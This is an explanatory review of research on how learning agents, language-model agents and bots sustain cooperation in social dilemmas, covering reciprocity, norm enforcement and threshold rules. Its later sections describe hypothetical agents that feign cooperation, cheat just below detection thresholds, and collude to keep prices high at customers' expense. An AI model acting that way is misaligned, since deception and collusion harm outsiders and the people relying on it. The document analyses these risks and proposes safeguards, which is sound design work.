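Selfish agents can learn to cooperate if their partners reciprocate. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent with four imitators in the game Cleanup. Agents earn rewards by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. The imitators received an extra reward for being as helpful as the selfish agent had recently been, so they followed a matching rule rather than a threshold rule.

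The selfish agent learned to start cleaning trips, which several imitators then joined. When the researchers put copies of it together without imitators and let them keep learning, contributions quickly fell. The agent had learned that cleaning was worthwhile with imitators around, but it had not acquired a norm that would last without them.

An agent that switches sharply between full cooperation and full defection may be better at teaching selfish partners to cooperate than one that matches their level of cooperation. In Coins, a two-player game, the imitators achieved less cooperation than an earlier agent that switched in this way. Eccles and colleagues think the switch gave the agent's partner a clearer signal. The comparison is indirect because they rebuilt the game rather than running both agents in the same version.

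Morri and colleagues compared an agent that switches with one that always cooperates. Each played against a selfish agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The games included the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a number from 2 to 10 and can gain by naming slightly less than their partner, and CleanUp-Lite, a small version of Cleanup. The table shows the sum of both players' rewards.

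| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO agents | Always-cooperative agent and PPO | Switching agent and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| CleanUp-Lite | not given | 14 | 18 | 16 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the always-cooperative agent earned 0.7 and its partner 3.7, so the partner exploited it almost fully. The switching agent brought the same kind of partner to near-complete cooperation. In CleanUp-Lite, where players mainly need to divide up the work, the always-cooperative agent did slightly better than the switching agent, though the results varied too much between runs to be sure. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often. A zap freezes the partner for five rounds, during which it can't clean.

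Agents may also learn to reciprocate without a built-in rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with half of the games against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen rules. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or knew from the start whom they were facing.

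Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps. First, playing with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt within a game. Second, another agent can exploit that adaptation by making the first one cooperate on unequal terms, which they call extortion. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Separate experiments support each step. The second step also shows a risk for designers, because an agent that adapts within a game but no longer learns between games is in the same position as the extorted agent.

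All these results except those in Cleanup come from two-player games. Morri and colleagues chose two-player games partly because they make it clear who defected and whom to punish. In the four-player linear game, an agent that withholds 20 tokens in response to one free rider deprives each of the other three players of 8 tokens, including the two who cooperated. If those two follow threshold rules, they may stop contributing too.

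### Learning to enforce norms

Sanctions that target individuals avoid this problem, and reinforcement-learning agents can learn to use them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that gather berries, some of them poisonous. Poison reduces the value of later berries only after 100 steps, so agents have trouble learning which berry harmed them (design described in the preprint, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021).

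The researchers introduced a taboo on the poisonous berry. Eating one marked an agent in a way that only the others could see. Agents gained 15 points for punishing a marked agent and lost 20 for punishing an unmarked one. They first learned to punish and then to avoid the berry, and the group did better than without the taboo, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved results further because it gave agents more practice in punishing. The researchers set the norm's content, and the agents complied in a world where others punished violations, so the experiment does not show that they internalised the norm.

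In other work, the agents form the norm themselves. In the preprint *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021; published in 2023), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a record of all punishments in the group, from which it learned to predict whether the others would punish a given behaviour. An agent that punished a behaviour received an extra reward if the predicted probability was at least 0.5 and a penalty if it was lower, so the threshold applied to enforcing a norm rather than to contributing.

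The extra reward strengthened patterns that arose by chance. In a game with berries of three colours, where berries grow faster if one colour dominates, groups with this motive were more likely to settle on a single colour, and they earned more. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did less well, though still better than agents without the motive. The agents also had to stop updating their predictions at some point, because when they never stopped, group rewards rose early in training and then fell. One possible reason is that once everyone avoids a behaviour, agents no longer see anyone punished for it and forget that it is wrong.

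### Programmed players in human groups

People may respond differently to programs that always cooperate than to other programs. In Suri and Watts's experiment, players programmed to contribute fully influenced only their immediate neighbours. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reviews similar work and reports that a few hidden bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, especially if they are spread out so that each interacts with different people. According to the review, this is because people wait for someone else to cooperate first, but become more likely to exploit others once they see many cooperators.

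The evidence for conditional bots is weaker. In one study in the review, well-dispersed hidden bots failed to raise cooperation whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. A single openly artificial bot succeeded by suggesting the exclusion of defectors and new connections between cooperators.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, compared bots that contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Each group of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a linear game with 100 tokens and a marginal per-capita return of 0.375. People saw only the group's total contribution. Half the groups believed the fourth player was human, and half knew it was an AI.

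Neither the label nor the bot's rule significantly affected how much the 236 participants gave. Compared with people who played with the unconditional cooperator, those who played with the matching bot gave 2.8 fewer tokens (95% confidence interval: 8.2 fewer to 2.6 more), and those who played with the free rider gave 1.1 more (4.5 fewer to 6.7 more).

These estimates hold constant what the other members, presumably including the bot, gave in the previous round, so they may leave out the main way a bot could influence people. The analysis also treats members of the same group as independent, although they respond to one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, average contributions followed largely overlapping paths under all three bots, which makes a large effect unlikely. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that one bot's behaviour is hard to pick out from a group total.

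A bot that matches last round's average also gives people little reason to change, because it never changes its contribution first and they can't tell that it is responding to them. Neither this experiment nor the review includes a bot that switches at a threshold, so it is unclear how people would react to one.

### When every agent waits

The simplest way to keep threshold agents from all waiting for one another is to have some contribute unconditionally from the start and to stagger the thresholds of the rest. Suppose ten agents have thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Two contribute in the first round, six in the second and all ten in the third. If any one agent never contributes, the other nine still end up contributing, whereas in the evenly spaced group described earlier, losing almost any agent stops others from contributing. But the four agents with the highest thresholds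 could also quit without stopping the other six, and they would then earn 68 tokens a round while the contributors earned 48.

Agents can also contribute in turn, each seeing what earlier agents gave. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) proposes this for groups of language models that share a task. In a simulated example, three agents need total contributions of 1.0. The first gives 0.267, expecting the others to make up the rest, and the next two give 1.0 each. The group passes its target with the second contribution. Taking turns prevents failure in this example, but the agents put in more than twice the necessary effort.

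A third option is to collect pledges and carry them out only if enough agents pledge. With the bonus described above, pledging can never lower an agent's reward. If too few others pledge, the agent keeps its tokens, and if enough do, it gains w − (1 − m) per token. The agent no longer needs to be 60% confident that enough others will contribute. This works only if the system that collects the pledges can also enforce them.

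### Feigned cooperation

Agents that respond to announced intentions invite others to make false promises, which would defeat the cautious cooperators on Szolnoki and Perc's grid. Agents can guard against this by counting completed transfers instead. Where that is impossible, they could pay a deposit that they lose if caught breaking a promise. Breaking a promise to contribute 20 tokens saves a net 12 tokens when m is 0.4, so the deposit must exceed 12 divided by the chance of detection. If the group detects half of all violations, the deposit must exceed 24 tokens.

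An agent can also cheat by too little to trigger the rule. Under the earnings threshold of 30 tokens in the earlier example, one of four players can withhold 4 tokens in every round. The others' earnings drop from 32 to 30.4, which triggers no response, and the cheat gains 2.4. Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that defecting brings no long-run gain covers only partners who push the agent's average below its threshold. A stricter threshold reduces this loss but causes more false alarms. Occasional checks of individual contributions would catch small-scale cheating without a stricter threshold.

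### Mistaken counts

An agent that sees only part of the group may misjudge how many contribute. Suppose six of its nine partners contribute, which is just enough to meet the threshold, but the agent sees a random three of them and expects two to be contributing. In 23% of rounds it sees one contributor or none and wrongly concludes that the group has fallen short. If it stops contributing only after two low samples in a row, the chance of a false alarm in any two consecutive rounds drops to 5%, but it takes longer to notice a real decline.

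Counting cooperators over several rounds also helps when agents take turns. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that both people and learning agents solved a river-cleaning game by taking turns. An agent that counted only the current round's cleaners would mistake turn-taking for widespread free riding.

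Agents can also misunderstand what counts as cooperation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed language models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, such as which door to use or how to queue. Members who broke a rule got a visible mark. After 200 steps of observation, the models had to complete tasks without breaking the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the rule.

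The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol kept one wrong belief despite 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it. These results suggest that a designer should state what counts as a contribution and not expect agents to infer it from others' behaviour. They don't mean that models cannot follow a threshold, because counting contributions is easier than inferring a hidden rule.

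### Cooperation that harms others

A threshold rule can sustain any joint behaviour, including behaviour that harms people outside the group. Suppose four sellers use agents to set prices. All four gain if prices stay high, but each can win customers by undercutting the rest, so the sellers are in a public goods game. Agents that keep prices high as long as enough others do would stabilise a cartel at the customers' expense. These agents would still score well on a test that measures only cooperation.

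Experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues show that agents can learn norms that do not suit the group. In their berry game, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some groups settled on blue because agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who did not. The agents were not setting prices, but their motive to enforce whatever the group enforces could also support a norm against undercutting.

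A designer could subtract a penalty h for each contributed token that harms outsiders. An agent then does better by contributing only if w > 1 − m + h. With m at 0.4 and a bonus of 1, a penalty above 0.4 removes the cooperative equilibrium. Setting the penalty requires the designer to recognise the harm in advance and estimate its size, which may be hard when agents find new ways to coordinate. For known harms such as price-fixing, a fixed prohibition that overrides the threshold rule is simpler, and it doesn't depend on how many other agents comply.

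### Choosing between fixed and conditional norms

An agent with a fixed norm to contribute can start cooperation, does not need to track what others contribute, and will not stop contributing because it mistakenly concludes that too few others are. But conditional rules limit exploitation and give selfish partners a reason to cooperate. The evidence that they encourage selfish partners to cooperate comes mainly from two-player games and from learning partners that have time to adapt. It is weakest for large groups and for people who see only the group's total contributions.

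*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hybrid of the two approaches, in which designers give agents an initial set of norms that the agents then develop through interaction. The decline that Vinitsky and colleagues saw when their agents never stopped updating is a reason to limit how long such norms can change.

Designers could reasonably fix the norms that protect outsiders and make contributions to the group conditional on what other agents do. Price-fixing is no less harmful when other agents do it too, whereas a contribution that nobody else matches may achieve little. The group would still need a few agents that contribute first. In the staggered group of ten, each of the two starters earns 12 tokens less in the first round than it would by free riding. If nobody joins them, they lose that amount in every round, so a designer could have them stop after a few attempts and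 try again later.
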